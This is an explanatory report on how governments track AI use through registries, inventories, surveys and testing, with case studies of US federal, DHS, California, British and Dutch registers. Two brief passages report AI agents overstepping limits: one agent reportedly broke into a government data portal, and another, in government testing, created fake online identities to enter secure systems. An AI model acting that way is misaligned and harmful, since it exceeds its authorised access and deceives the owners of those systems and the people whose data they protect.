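# How governments find out which AI systems are in use in their countries

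## What a government needs to know, and where it can get it

Governments learn which artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in use in their countries mostly from the organisations that build or run them. A hospital knows what software its radiologists use, and the company that sold the software knows how it performed in testing, but a health ministry knows neither until somebody tells it. That can take months. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into a government data portal in June 2026, and that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, e-mailed an Australian agency about it in September.

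*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) dates the first significant public list to 2019, when the mayor of New York ordered one for the algorithmic tools used by the city's own agencies. By 2024 a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had counted 69 active public repositories of algorithms worldwide, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026). Compulsory lists remain rare. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that 35 of 36 governments used AI somewhere in their work. Three had a mandatory repository of those uses, and ten more had a voluntary one.

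A state may want to know which AI systems are in use and where, what they can do, and what has gone wrong with them. The organisation that uses a system (the deployer, in legal language) knows that it is in use. The organisation that developed or sold it (the provider) usually knows more about what it can do, and the person harmed by a failure may be the first to know of it. A state needs to gather each kind of information separately. A laboratory test can show that a model writes working attack code, but not which banks have installed it. Similarly, a count of accidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems are in use, since ten accidents is a far higher rate among twenty systems than among twenty thousand.

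### Six ways of finding out

An inventory is a list that an organisation keeps of the AI systems it uses itself. A registry is a list that an authority keeps, in which others must or may enter their systems. Official names do not reliably follow this distinction, and Das and Guha found similar labels on instruments with quite different legal status and purpose. Registries are an old tool. Food facilities that supply the American market register their names, addresses and product categories with the US Food and Drug Administration, and the European Union's chemicals law requires suppliers to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year, with toxicological data. Registries also vary in purpose. A comparison of Chinese and British AI registers, cited in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, found functions ranging from public disclosure to approval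 before a product reaches the market.

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell an authority about a system or an event within a set time. If that time starts only when a company becomes aware of an event, a company that puts less effort into finding events will have less to report. An incident database collects records of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The records come from news stories, submissions from the public or compulsory reports. Laws generally define "AI incident" more narrowly than this.

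All four of these depend on somebody coming forward, but a sample survey does not. A statistics office picks the firms, asks each whether it uses AI, and scales the answers up to the whole economy. Firms still report on themselves, but they can't avoid being counted by failing to register. The result is a proportion, without names. In government testing, officials or their contractors run a system themselves and watch what it does, which shows what the system can do but not who is using it. Britain's AI Security Institute caught an agent creating fake online identities to get into secure systems this way, as Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

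### The case for the state looking for itself

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI instead of waiting for news of it. Jess Whittlestone was at a Cambridge University research centre and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. Clark's employer is relevant because AI companies know things about AI that governments don't.

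Whittlestone and Clark's argument starts from an information asymmetry, in which one side knows much more than the other. Companies know what they are about to release, while governments find out about a technology such as face recognition or deepfakes (convincing fake video) only once it has spread. By then they can either leave the harm alone or legislate in a hurry with little understanding of the technology. The usual remedy is a meeting of experts, but these meetings are too infrequent and too slow. Yet much of the missing information is already public, because AI researchers publish openly and score their systems on shared tests. Governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, and Whittlestone and Clark thought they could use measurements of AI in the same way.

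Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to detect changes. They use face recognition as their example. In 2018 a research project named Gender Shades tested products from five companies and found that performance varied with people's gender and skin type. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark want audits like these to run continuously. They also suggest that governments try counting deployed systems by sector and monitoring cases of harm nationally. In their view, governments could subcontract some of the work but should set the questions and keep the data, partly so that the answers fit policy decisions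 and partly so that the state gains staff who understand the technology.

They predicted that if governments did nothing, firms would exploit the gap to deploy harmful systems, policymakers would keep being surprised, and industry would fund measurement that served its own interests. The prediction about surprise has held up well. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Five years after the proposal, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described policymakers' access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems as limited.

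In a footnote to the plan, Whittlestone and Clark explain that governments would examine what an ordinary customer can buy and would not seek privileged access to a company's internal property. This limit made the proposal easier to accept, but it leaves out every system that a company runs only for itself. The limit matters more now than it did in 2021. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a company's internal systems may be more capable than anything it has released.

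A registry with legal force would reach further. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes national registries for generative models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers would have to give the registry confidential descriptions of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and it would be unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. This ban would be the main means of enforcement. Customers would have reason to ask for proof of registration, and removing a model from the registry, the minimum penalty for deceptive disclosure, would leave it without a lawful market.

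The registry would impose no other requirements on the models. It was meant to show the state who was building what before the state decided on rules. The proposal also treats evasion as informative, because a developer who avoids so light a duty deserves a closer look. But the authority would first have to find that developer, and the registry would not help it do so. Open-weight models would be especially hard to police, because anyone can download and run their files without the developer knowing.

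In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments need early visibility into AI development because they may one day judge it too dangerous to continue. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a state can hope to find. The finished model runs on only a few chips, its files are easy to copy, and nobody has a method of proving to a rival state that every copy is gone. A government that first hears of a dangerous model after its training has therefore missed the stage when stopping it was practicable. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, Barnett wants governments to start early with, at a minimum, compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers, and possibly also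 outside audits, interviews with staff and inspectors who work permanently inside the companies.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that restraint will be necessary. A reader who thinks that very unlikely won't find the need for information urgent, but Whittlestone and Clark's more ordinary reasons for wanting it still apply.

### Objections

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report to it every quarter, and the comments it received are a fair sample of industry's objections to such schemes. The department estimated that reporting would take up to fifteen companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, replied that, judging by its members' experience, the work would take considerably longer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce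 (2024) said much the same after surveying its own members. Neither gave a figure. One person can work 333 hours in about two months, and even ten times as much would occupy roughly two people full time, which companies that train frontier models can afford. The worry is more serious for small developers. Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the rule did not cover small entities, but ITIF feared in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that the rule would disproportionately burden open-source projects, which do not fit ordinary ideas of ownership.

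ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed that the government should collect data on the industry but objected to a threshold based on the computation used to train a model. Laws usually measure this in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and ITIF argued that such a threshold would miss models that perform well with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that support this, in which better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about a ninth as much in two years. McKernon and colleagues accept computation as a stand-in for capability until tests of capability improve. They would register any model that passed at least one of several thresholds for computation, training data and size. The computation threshold would be much lower, at 10^23 FLOP,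 in fields such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and they expect to revise the numbers continually.

Kolt and colleagues observe that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal liability for what it reports.

The usual answer to concerns about trade secrets is to keep the information confidential. Under Hadfield and colleagues' plan, companies would keep their models and training data, and only officials would see the descriptions. They contrasted this with the draft AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database. Confidentiality prevents researchers, journalists and the people a system affects from checking the entries. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving technical details only to government, but sharing information about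 risks, incidents and safeguards with other participating developers and independent experts as well as government.

A registry that held the training methods of every leading developer would also be worth stealing. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and asked for isolated storage, with nothing sensitive sent by e-mail. Proponents answer that the registry should be highly secure, but that is only an aim. Collecting less is a better answer. *AI Model Registries* asks for a high-level description of a model's architecture and general information about the hardware. Such a registry would contain less for a thief to steal, but it would also give the government less information.

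Governments may also collect information that nobody reads. SIIA warned that the volume of data could be too large to be useful, and Whittlestone and Clark say their scheme would naturally fail if a government set up a measurement body with no connection to the people who make decisions. They would start with small projects for officials who already need the answer. This is sensible, but it conflicts somewhat with Barnett's advice to gather information before anyone knows which threshold will matter, because at first nobody would need that information day to day. Appointing resident inspectors might be one way to give it a regular reader.

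### Coverage and accuracy

A list's coverage is the share of all systems or incidents that it includes. Calculating coverage requires an estimate of the total number of systems or incidents that doesn't come from the list. A list's accuracy is how true, complete and current its entries are.

A hypothetical ministry's register has 50 entries. Auditors visit its offices and find 200 systems in use, 40 of which are in the register, so coverage is 20%. The other ten entries may be duplicates, retired systems or plans that never went live, in which case the register is also inaccurate. Or they may be real systems that the auditors missed. If the auditors searched without consulting the register and found only 40 of its 50 systems, they probably missed about a fifth of the unregistered systems too. The true total would then be about 250, and the register's 50 systems would still be 20% of it. An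 audit can therefore measure coverage without finding every system, as long as it finds a representative sample. In practice, large, well-known systems are more likely to appear in both the register and the audit, which makes coverage look higher than it is.

Real lists are seldom audited this way, but comparing two of them can hint at how complete they are. Das and Guha assembled 8,368 records from 17 national and international sources covering 72 countries, and found that sources on the same country overlapped only partly. Two nearly complete lists of the same thing would overlap almost entirely, so either the lists have large gaps or they count different things. Das and Guha also distinguish fields that a register didn't include from fields that an agency left blank. Few registers had fields for appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation, and those with more fields often had many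 left blank.

Without knowing how many AI systems the ministry actually uses, it is also hard to tell whether use is growing. Suppose its register doubles to 100 entries a year later. The ministry may be using twice as much AI, or it may be using the same amount and officials have started filling in a form they used to ignore, or someone has widened the definition to include spam filters. Recording the date each system came into use would help to tell these apart, since a new entry for an old system points to better reporting or a wider definition. A second audit would also help.

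Most of the information in these lists is self-reported, meaning that it comes from the party whose system it concerns. An independent check is evidence that does not rely on that party, such as an audit, a survey sample, a government test or a report from someone harmed. Many sources fall between the two, and at one end is the voluntary self-report that nobody examines. The computer scientist Toby Walsh complained about this in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, saying "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening". Making the report compulsory gets more parties to file one, and penalties for deception give them a reason to be careful, but they still supply the information themselves. The twice-yearly confirmation of entries that McKernon and colleagues propose is of this kind, since the developer does the confirming. The American programme for laboratories that handle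 dangerous pathogens and toxins goes further by requiring them to register and then sending inspectors to confirm what they disclosed. Even a government test can depend on the company, if the model is not on sale and the testers have to ask for it.

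## The United States government's inventories of its own AI

A government should find its own AI easier to count than anyone else's, because it can order the staff who know about it to answer. The United States has required its agencies to list their AI since December 2020, and Britain and the Netherlands also keep public lists of government algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces the American requirement to Executive Order 13960. In that order, President Trump directed agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. Two years later, Congress wrote the requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2023, and required agencies to make the lists public. The present rules come from an April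 2025 memo by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

### What agencies report

Each entry describes a "use case", a particular purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI. An agency that uses one chatbot for three purposes may make three entries for it, but it makes only one entry for a tool with a single purpose, even if the tool has 10,000 users.

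Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency gives each AI use case a name and an identification number, and describes the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefits and the system's outputs. It also reports the stage of development, the date the system went into operation, the vendor, the data used for the model and whether the system handles personal information. The inventory includes pilots and systems still in development, and retired systems stay on it for one more year. An agency that is unsure whether to report a use case should report it.

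Agencies have to report less about everyday office software. OMB lists twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and writing code, and an agency only has to certify that it has them. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it means the most widespread AI in government barely affects the total. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot such as ChatGPT to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

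The most consequential part of an entry is the "high-impact" label, which applies when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that affects a person's rights or safety in a legally binding or otherwise significant way. FedScoop explains that OMB presumes certain uses qualify, including many in law enforcement and biometrics. An agency can examine a particular case and decide that it does not. For a high-impact system in full operation, the agency must fill in nine more fields, on matters such as testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals. Most are multiple choice. For instance, the agency reports whether it tested the system before deployment, but there is no field for the results. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

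The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies submit nothing. Other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system, and most basic and applied research. They may also keep an entry out of the public version on the same grounds that would justify refusing a freedom-of-information request, though OMB forbids them to do so to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The Pentagon has its own classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, which auditors reviewed for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Congress's auditors can therefore see some of what the public count leaves out, although an "activity" may not be the same as a use case.

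### From 1,757 uses to 3,611

The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, contains 3,611 use cases, 445 of them high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 56 agencies and reported 105% growth from 1,757 use cases the year before. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed those 1,757 use cases, from 37 agencies, on 17 December 2024, but OMB later raised the total to 2,133, according to a later copy of the page, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). The increase from the revised total is 69%.

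NASA alone accounted for more than a quarter of that increase. It reported 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025, the second-highest total of any agency, though its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. The total rose largely because NASA had started listing research and development projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of the 2022 inventories, had found that NASA and the Commerce Department reported the most uses of any agency. New guidance for 2024 then clarified which research counted, and officials at NASA and the Energy Department told GAO that their totals had dropped as a result.

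Without NASA, the government's total rose by 51%. The Department of Energy's entries more than quadrupled, to 340, and excluding them too lowers the rise to about 40%, although some of that department's growth may be real. Even the 40% reflects both new uses and fuller reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who had analysed the data, told FedScoop that the overall growth probably came from both, and also from NASA.

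The total is also a poor measure of how much AI the government has in operation. Most entries are for systems in pilot or at an earlier stage, and about 9% are for systems that agencies have already retired. In the 2022 inventories, an even smaller share was in operation, about 200 of some 1,200 uses. A better measure would count the systems that went into operation each year, using the dates on the form, and track each one by its identification number. However, some agencies do not maintain these numbers, so a renamed system can look like a new one.

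The high-impact figure is even harder to compare. Under President Biden, agencies labelled uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and 351 of the 2,133 uses in the revised 2024 list, about 16%, had one or both labels. The Trump administration merged the two into a single high-impact label and changed the criteria, and the share fell to 12%. NASA's research projects account for part of the fall, since only one of the agency's 425 entries is high-impact. Another 110 entries are in a new category for uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Counting those would raise the share to about 15%.

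Wirtschafter found that many agencies justified such decisions by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for anything, a test she considers "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, finds the test hard to apply, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover far more systems, including harmless ones such as a search tool that an official consults, and not all of them would deserve an impact assessment. But agencies would find it harder to argue that a system falls outside it.

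### What the auditors checked

GAO's 2023 review covered 23 large civilian agencies, three of which said they had no AI to report. GAO compared the other 20 agencies' inventories with the official instructions. Five inventories gave comprehensive information about every entry. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not stating what stage a system had reached, and two of the inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories.

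Checking an inventory against the instructions will reveal blank fields and inconsistent answers, but somebody has to look at the system itself to find out whether an answer is true. GAO did this in a separate review of cybersecurity AI at the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inventory listed two such systems, and GAO found that one of them was not AI. The department had not been verifying that entries belonged on the list.

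Neither of these checks will find a system that nobody entered in the inventory. GAO looked for missing systems at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS had reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022. By June 2025 its internal inventory had 126, of which 77 were still in development. The public could see at most 61, because the other 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. More than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the AI would benefit the agency.

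The auditors looked for omissions by reading IRS documents and interviewing the officials responsible for systems that seemed to be missing. Those officials said the agency had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases. None of these tools was in the inventory, even the internal version. The omissions prove that the inventory was incomplete, but not how much was missing. They are worrying because software that helps build criminal cases is about as consequential as anything a tax agency runs. GAO thought better internal communication and quality checks would fix the problem, which suggests that the auditors saw it more as disorganisation than concealment. The IRS agreed to all eight of the report's recommendations.

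The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, first published an inventory in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline and more than three years after Congress required publication. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency had been using AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a machine-learning tool to combat fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 it had an internal list of 21 uses. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 the agency had paused or decommissioned these or had never deployed them. It still had to report, because OMB's instructions cover planned and recently retired systems. GAO recommended that the agency define who is responsible for reporting, and the agency agreed.

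### The dispute over Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security runs border control, immigration enforcement and airport screening, so errors in its systems can lead to someone's detention or deportation. Its AI inventory grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active uses in the next edition, which Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called a significant achievement.

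GAO had found gaps in the department's 2023 list, but *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in February 2026 GAO found the required information in the list published the month before. GAO was probably following up on its December 2023 recommendation to include the required information and follow the instructions. That October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. They also argued that the inventory gives the public too little detail to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

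Both findings can hold, partly because an agency can complete the form without revealing much. For example, ICE officers use the Mobile Fortify app to send photographs of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection. The department lists the app as high-impact and in use since 20 May 2025. It answered the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gave no monitoring results or error rate, and ICE stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. An auditor checking for required information would find the answer present, even though a person misidentified by the app would learn almost nothing from it about how often that happens.

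The high-impact label also determines how much the department has to disclose. ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting, extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers check these leads before deciding what to do. The department presumed that ELITE was high-impact but then determined that it was not, so its inventory entry can omit the fields on safeguards. The department avoids the label by pointing to human review, a defence that Froude (2026) calls a fallacy in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. An officer who verifies an address may catch a mistake, but officers can only verify the addresses they receive, so the software still influences where they look.

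The list has also changed since GAO's finding. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared a version posted in July with January's. Customs and Border Protection had removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers, without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE had moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage. Pilots that are limited in scale and duration do not have to meet the minimum safeguards. ICE had also deleted its answers about safeguards for the reader, all of which had read "in-progress". The July version no longer listed a customer-service assistant at the Transportation Security Administration that had been in use since December 2024.

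Some of the changes were improvements. The department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards and reclassified one screening tool as high-impact. It also gave more detail, including the vendor and risks, about a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews, which it said had been in operation since June 2025. In its January list, the department had marked that tool as not yet deployed, so in February the required field was filled in but wrong.

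Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's charge that the department broke the rules is also plausible. OMB had told agencies to update their inventories to reflect the safeguards due by 3 April, and the department did so months late. According to GAO, agencies must also publish a summary of each decision about whether a system is high-impact, but the July inventory had none for the travellers' identity tool. EconoTimes reports that the department's inspector general had earlier found 66 uses that the department listed in its internal inventory but kept out of the public one without formal justification. A check of the fields in the published entries would have missed all 66. GAO's February finding is good evidence that the department had filled in the form but weak evidence about the systems it described.

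### California's count of zero

California's Assembly Bill 302 (2023) requires the state's Department of Technology to inventory "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies every year. The law excludes the University of California, the legislature and the courts. For its first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department e-mailed 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

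The state later made clear that this was wrong. The corrections department had used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners, for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The employment department had a fraud-detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. The inventory therefore covered none of the high-risk systems the state was using.

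The definition treats a system as high-risk if it helps to make, or replaces, a discretionary human decision with "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. On paper this is wider than the federal label, because the system only has to assist with the decision. It resembles the test that Friedler prefers.

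But each agency applied the definition to itself. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* advised agencies that needed help interpreting the law to contact their own lawyers. The law leaves room for interpretation, because a system has to issue a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and has to affect people materially. COMPAS helps to choose a prisoner's rehabilitation programme, and a cautious lawyer could have argued that this is not a decision with a significant legal effect. Agencies also had good reason to decide that a system did not qualify, since reporting one means describing its benefits, the alternatives, the safeguards and the data it uses, and there is no penalty for failing to report.

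The department also did little to test the answers. Researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson made a public records request for the data. They write in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026) that they received a single spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" and a "no" for every agency.

The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), lists six systems in use. Three, including COMPAS, belong to the corrections department. California State University uses two, one to supervise remote examinations and one to detect AI-written work. The sixth looks for fraud in unemployment claims. The report also lists a system being developed to analyse cannabis packaging and a discontinued experiment with a language model that reviewed job applications.

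The department attributed the increase to a more thorough evaluation, which included interviewing agencies about their systems. But it held these interviews with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, so they could lead to the removal of a system that did not belong on the list but were much less likely to uncover one that an agency had left off. Six agencies withdrew their entries after reassessing them. At least one withdrawal looks reasonable, since the Department of Finance had reported a tool for analysing legislation. Of the 175 agencies that answered the survey, 165 never reported a high-risk system, and the department describes no interviews with them. An agency could correct an omission by sending a supplementary answer, but only if it noticed the omission itself.

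Copeland and Glaberson believe two systems are still missing: an assessment system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and a model that sorts patients in Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance programme, by risk. Both concern health care, which the law mentions by name. They conclude that regulating government technology through transparency is bound to fail, and that it helps to entrench the systems by treating their use as normal. The first conclusion goes a little too far. Once the state had published its count of zero, journalists could check it against the corrections department's earlier public statements. They did so within the year, and the next report included COMPAS.

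## The British and Dutch registers of government algorithms

Federal agencies in the United States have to list most of their uses of AI and mark the high-impact ones. Britain asks its departments to publish only the tools that affect the public. Departments record these tools on a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2021 and made mandatory for central departments in 2024. The government publishes the completed records in a single repository on its website, while the United States has a collection of inventories.

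### What a British record contains

Each record has a short part for the general reader, which describes what the tool does and why the organisation uses it, and a longer part for specialists. The longer part lists the tool's owner, supplier, model and data, and the risks the organisation has assessed. It also explains how the tool is used in a decision, what staff do with its output, and how people can appeal. Few of the registers that Das and Guha compared cover appeals or risks.

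A tool is in scope if it significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public, as Ian Murray, a technology minister, explained in a written answer to Parliament, *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026). It does not have to be AI. The tax authority's digital assistant, which helps customers find information, clearly qualifies. A Land Registry tool that picks out differences between application forms and other documents is harder to classify, since a caseworker still handles the application. The organisation that owns the tool initially decides whether it is in scope. It can also withhold all or part of a record on grounds similar to those in freedom-of-information law, such as national security.

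The standard has no statutory basis. In a second answer that February, Murray described it as a policy mandate that binds all departments, as well as those arm's-length bodies (public organisations that ministers fund but do not run day to day) that serve the public or deal with it directly. It therefore does not cover councils or police forces. The government enforces the mandate through its controls on technology spending. Before a team gets money for a tool within scope, it must commit to publishing a record. This gives the government more leverage than an e-mailed reminder, but it should work best for new purchases. There may be no funding request to hold up if a department already owns a tool, builds one with its existing staff or receives one in a software update. Somebody also has to check later that the team published the record it promised.

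### What outsiders found in Britain

By 23 November 2026 the repository held 157 records. The government cannot say what share of the tools in scope this is, because it has no total count of them. When asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government, Murray gave no number and said that no single reporting mechanism "centrally tallies every operational tool". In November a minister told Parliament that nobody centrally tracked departments' use of AI models either, although the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, was planning a central view.

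*Use of artificial intelligence in government* (National Audit Office, 2024) comes closest to a total count of AI uses in British government. The auditors, who examine public spending for Parliament, surveyed 89 bodies in autumn 2023, including the main departments and most of the larger arm's-length bodies, and 87 replied. Thirty-two had at least one use of AI in full operation, and together they reported 74 such uses. The survey left out simple rule-based automation, AI included by default in existing software (such as spam filters), and officials' occasional use of public chatbots. The auditors found that the transparency standard was "not widely used" at the time.

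The British register has 157 records and the survey counted only 74 uses of AI, but this does not show that the register is complete. The survey is three years old, and 61 bodies were then piloting or planning AI, with a median of four uses each. That implies at least 150 more uses, and about 50 of those bodies expected to have their first one running within a year. The register can also include algorithms that are not AI, while the survey included AI that the public never encounters. Only six of the 32 bodies used AI to deal with the public or serve it directly, though 21 used it to support operational decisions, some of which would be within the standard's scope.

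The figure of 74 is probably too low as well. Only 15 of the 32 bodies told the National Audit Office that they always or usually identified uses of AI at the level of the whole organisation before putting them into operation. In the other 17, whoever filled in the survey may not have known about every system that other teams were running, and would have the same trouble filling in the register.

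Outsiders can also request information from individual public bodies under freedom-of-information law. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), an article in the trade publication Army Technology, reports the result of one such request. The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track this use and leaves individual staff to verify information that AI has generated. Drafting help of this kind would mostly fall outside both the standard and the auditors' survey, so the finding does not reveal a missing record. It does show a limit of these requests, which only give access to information that a public body already holds.

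The Public Law Project, a legal charity, has used such requests and other public documents to build its own register, Tracking Automated Government. It opened in 2023 with more than 40 tools, including one the Home Office uses to select couples for investigation as possible sham marriages. The official repository held fewer than ten tools at the time. The charity's register can't show how complete the official repository is, because the charity finds only what somebody thought to ask about and an official agreed to disclose. But a tool that is on the charity's register, within the standard's scope and absent from the official repository is a definite omission unless an exemption applies, and a journalist or an MP can ask about it by name.

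### The Dutch register and the benefits scandal

The Dutch register grew out of a scandal over childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, and algorithms had a central role in picking out the suspects, as Dutch News reported in *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. That month the opposition politician Jesse Klaver put forward a motion that led in part to the Algoritmeregister, a public list of the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use. The government launched it in 2022.

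Like the British standard, the Dutch register covers more than AI, which affects every count that follows. A program that applies the rules of a benefits law to decide who qualifies is an algorithm, but it is not AI as Dutch auditors define it, because people wrote its instructions. A program that has learned from old cases which claims look suspicious is both an algorithm and AI. The register is also open to municipalities and other local bodies, which use most of the AI in the Dutch public sector according to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024).

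No general Dutch law requires public bodies to list their algorithms in the register. Parliament asked the government to consider such a duty. Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible for digital affairs, replied in September 2025 that it was not opportune for now. By then the register held 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 at the start of the year, according to his reply, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The increase alone does not show how many algorithms were still missing.

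### The Court of Audit's count

The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch Court of Audit, surveyed AI use in central government for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). It chose 70 ministries, agencies and other national bodies for their effect on citizens and businesses. It asked each to complete a questionnaire for every AI system it was using, was experimenting with, or had experimented with in the previous five years. The questions covered what the system did, what stage it had reached, how well it worked, whether anybody had documented its risks, and which risk category of the EU's AI Act it was likely to fall into. All 70 replied, but some ministries answered jointly, so the results refer to 69 organisations. The Court contacted organisations that had left columns blank and interviewed 11 of them in depth.

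The organisations reported 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were current experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. Forty organisations used AI, 15 were only experimenting and 14 had no experience with it. The police had the most systems in use, with 23, followed by the employee insurance agency UWV, which pays unemployment benefit, with 10. The Court looked for the 433 systems in the national register and found 22, or 5%.

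The Court also asked whether the organisations had weighed the risks before or during use. They said they had for 132 of the 287 systems that had not ended (46%), had not for 81, and did not know for 74. Some explained that an experiment was at too early a stage to assess, which is reasonable if they assess the system before using it on real cases. Others had skipped the assessment because the system used only public information or no personal data. A third of the systems that the organisations themselves considered high-risk had no assessment. The existing assessments ranged from full studies of the effects on human rights to quick checklists, and the Court did not examine their quality.

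Organisations also could not say whether 42 of the 120 systems in use had met expectations. Even a perfect register of all 120 would therefore not have shown a minister whether those 42 worked.

The answers about risk categories deserve the most caution. Organisations rated 155 of the 287 live systems as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and could not place the remaining 42. The AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems and none on minimal-risk ones. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, concluded in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024) that there is "an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk", and called for some form of outside control. Three organisations that use AI to compare fingerprints had rated their systems differently, one as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. All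 three could be right, since the category depends on what a system is for, but someone would have to examine the systems to find out.

### What the 5% means

Members of the Dutch Senate later quoted the 5% figure as the share of high-risk systems in the register, which the Court had not measured. The 433 systems also include abandoned systems, experiments that were never used on a real case, and tools for searching internal documents. Many of these did not belong in the register under the policy of the time. The state secretary made this point when MPs asked about the low number, replying in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2024) that the report made it hard to estimate what percentage of the systems that should be registered was missing.

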